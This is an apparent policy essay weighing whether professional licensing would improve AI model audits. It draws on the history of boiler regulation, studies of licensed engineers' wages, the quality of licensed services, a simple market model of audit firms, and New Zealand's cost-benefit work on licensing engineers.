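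Some of that gap may reflect other changes, since the rate had already fallen by about 80 percent between the late 1820s and 1850 as builders improved their pumps, gauges and ironwork. Licensing also began at the same time as the pressure tests, so the statistics can't separate their effects. Langlois and colleagues particularly credit the tests. This seems right, because a pressure test could reveal a weak boiler regardless of its operator's skill.

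Boilers on land remained dangerous for much longer. In 1880, 170 of them exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The book *Steam* reports 198 explosions in 1887 and a similar ten-year average. By then the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had spent two decades inspecting the boilers it insured, and Design World credits those inspections with raising standards. The number of boilers was probably growing quickly, so each one could have been getting safer even if the number of explosions stayed level.

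In 1905 a boiler exploded in a Massachusetts shoe factory, killing 58 people. *140 Years and Counting*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), explains that the state responded by setting up a board to write boiler rules, which it published in 1908. ASME followed in 1915 with a national code for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers, and most states later wrote it into law. The code applied to boilers regardless of who designed them.

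Only a handful of states licensed engineers in 1915, so licensing can't explain much of any early improvement in boiler safety. The boiler code is a more likely cause, but explosions became rare during the twentieth century partly because steel improved and factories replaced steam engines with electric motors.

The code may also have lowered prices. Before it, manufacturers had to satisfy different rules in different states. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, the state's largest boiler manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after California adopted the code than in the previous ten, and built them 30 percent cheaper, although California's boiler makers had feared that a national code would let eastern companies take over their market. This is only one company's experience, but a common standard would plausibly let manufacturers build the same boiler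 for more customers.

The effect of licensing on building safety is also hard to isolate. California's public schools have done well in earthquakes since 1933, but the state introduced plan checks and site inspections along with the licensing rule. Licensing may deserve some of the credit for a good code, because codes need competent people to apply them. AI regulators can't yet rely on regulating the product alone, because nobody has found an equivalent of the water test for a frontier model.

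### Engineers' pay and hours

If licensing keeps many people out of engineering, it should raise the pay of those who get in. Hur and colleagues tested this with 2001 to 2012 data on civil, electrical and industrial engineers from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. They scored each state's licensing law on its requirements for education, experience, continuing education and four kinds of exam. Texas and Illinois were among the strictest states in 2009, with 9 points, while Virginia had 1.

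Engineers in the strictest states earned about 2 percent more than engineers elsewhere. After Hur and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age and schooling, and for lasting differences between states, the gap shrank to 0.7 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Engineers in strict states also worked about 0.9 percent more hours, but that difference, like the adjusted pay gap, could easily be due to chance. The adjusted results for each of the three specialties were equally inconclusive.

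The adjusted estimates link a professional exam requirement to wages about 10 percent lower, which goes against the theory. Hur and colleagues describe the effect as small, but 10 percent is a large difference in pay. The estimate depends on just two states, Ohio and Arkansas, which introduced the requirement during the period, so something else in their economies may well explain the lower wages.

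The study's main weakness is that it measures which law covered an engineer, not whether the engineer had a license. If strict rules raised license holders' pay by 10 percent and didn't affect anyone else's, the average pay of electrical engineers would rise by only 0.9 percent, because only about 9 percent of them have a license. That is far too little for this study to detect. The study is therefore decent evidence that stricter rules haven't raised engineers' average pay much, but weak evidence about the value of holding a license. It also compares strict licensing only with lax licensing, so it doesn't show how pay would differ without licensing.

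Studies of other occupations find larger effects. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* finds that a 10 percent increase in regulatory restrictions raises hourly wages by 3.3 percent. Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries* reports that the economist Samuel Dodini compared people in the same occupation on either side of state borders and found they earned about 8 percent more where the state required a license. The effect may be smaller for engineers because the industrial exemption leaves license holders with so many unlicensed competitors.

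### Service quality in other occupations

Recent studies mostly find that licensing makes little difference to the quality of service customers receive. A study of Uber drivers, summarized in CLEAR's *Research*, used passengers' ratings and driving data. Houston stopped requiring a license partway through the study, and drivers who joined afterward did as well on both measures as the licensed drivers. The Institute for Justice (2022) compared Yelp ratings for service businesses in neighboring states with different licensing rules. It found no significant difference in seven of nine comparisons, and higher ratings under the lighter rules in the other two.

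The institute campaigns against licensing, so it had a reason to prefer this result, but the Uber study supports the same conclusion. The bigger problem is that ratings reflect what customers notice. A diner can rate a restaurant's food but not the strength of its roof. The Institute for Justice's *Prior Research Findings* describes a survey in which less than 1 percent of people who had hired someone for home improvements gave licensing as a reason for their choice, while 13 percent mentioned reviews. They may not have cared about licenses, or they may have assumed that everyone had one.

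Licensing looks better in studies that measure deaths. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists a 2020 study by D. Mark Anderson and colleagues that linked early midwife licensing to lower maternal mortality, which fits Law and Kim's results for doctors. It also lists a 2022 study which found that requiring accountants to complete 150 hours of college credit had no effect on their quality, as measured by promotions and time at a firm. Midwives were learning how to prevent specific, well-understood causes of death. A license for AI auditors would need to teach or test something equally useful, and requiring extra years of education might not do that.

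### Two auditors or eight

Hur and colleagues also give a simple model of how licensing affects prices. Applied to AI audits, the model has n identical firms that each carry out q audits, for a total of Q = nq. The price of an audit is 1 − aQ, so it falls as firms offer more audits. Each firm's total cost is bq + cq², so each additional audit costs more than the last, perhaps because the firm has to pay overtime.

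A firm chooses q to maximize its profit, taking the other firms' output as given:

profit = q(1 − aQ) − bq − cq²

One more audit earns the price, 1 − aQ, but also pushes down the price of the firm's other audits, which costs it aq. The extra work costs b + 2cq. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the cost:

1 − aQ − aq = b + 2cq

Replacing Q with nq and solving for q gives

q = (1 − b)/(an + a + 2c)

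With a = 1, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, this becomes q = 0.8/(n + 2). Two firms each produce 0.2, for a total of 0.4 and a price of 0.60. Eight firms each produce 0.08, for a total of 0.64 and a price of 0.36. Suppose a price of 1 means $5 million and a quantity of 1 means 100 audits a year.

| Licensed firms | Audits per firm | Total audits | Price per audit | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | $3.0 million | $30 million |
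| 4 | 13.3 | 53 | $2.3 million | $13 million |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | $1.8 million | $4.8 million |

With only two firms, developers pay two-thirds more for each audit and commission 24 fewer audits. Each firm earns about six times the profit it would with seven competitors, which is a good reason not to let existing firms write the entry exam alone.

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real costs or how many firms would qualify. The model assumes that all firms do equally good work, that unlicensed firms can't compete, and that no buyer is big enough to bargain. The last assumption is doubtful because so few companies train frontier models. A developer that needs several audits could probably negotiate a lower price.

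Compulsory audits would change the result the other way. In the model, developers respond to high prices by commissioning fewer audits. Developers in Illinois won't have that choice from 2028, so if few firms can do the work, those firms could charge much more than the model predicts. High prices might eventually attract new firms, but only as fast as people could qualify, which England's shortage of building inspectors suggests can take years.

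### Paying more to protect outsiders

Higher prices may be worth paying if the audits are better. When a developer and an auditor agree on a price, neither has enough reason to consider the harm that a careless audit could cause other people.

In the model, going from eight audit firms to two cuts the number of audits from 64 to 40 and costs developers and auditors a combined $41 million or so a year, after counting the auditors' higher profits. That is about $1 million per remaining audit. If the eight firms' audits would have prevented no harm to outsiders, a strict license is worthwhile as long as each remaining audit prevents more than $1 million in such harm. But if each of the 64 audits would already have prevented $1 million in harm, each of the 40 has to prevent more than $2.6 million, because they must also make up for the 24 lost audits.

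New Zealand's government commissioned a similar calculation for engineers. Carrick, Barton and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Occupational regulatory regime for engineers* that licensing only those in high-risk fields, such as structural and fire safety engineering, would add NZ$32 million in costs over 25 years. At the official value of a life, NZ$4.56 million, licensing would have to save one life every two years to cover that cost. Registering all the other engineers as well would add about NZ$1.36 billion, mostly for compulsory training, and would have to save more than 21 lives a year to break even on safety alone.

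The CTV building in Christchurch killed 115 people when it collapsed in the 2011 earthquake, and a royal commission found that its designer had been working beyond their competence. If New Zealand could otherwise expect one such disaster every 25 years, licensing engineers only in high-risk fields would need to prevent about a ninth of the deaths to justify its cost. Carrick and colleagues had no data on whether licensing prevents engineering failures. They assumed that it would reduce earthquake defects in commercial buildings by 1 to 3 percent, which they called speculative.

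The cabinet approved both parts of the plan in 2022. MBIE's *Establishing a new occupational regulatory regime for professional engineers* (2022) put the cost at up to NZ$3,000 per engineer a year, though MBIE expected the actual cost to be much lower. Officials had begun work on a bill by mid-2023, according to Engineering New Zealand (2023), but voters elected a new government that October.

The case for a narrow AI license is similar. If a failure could kill many people, even a small improvement in auditing would justify high fees, but license holders would have to find more problems than other auditors do. AI regulators could test this much more easily than engineering boards can. Before making a license compulsory, a regulator could plant faults in a set of models, have auditors who passed its exam and auditors who failed it check the same models, and count the faults each group found.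 If the two groups did equally well, the exam would be restricting supply without improving audits.
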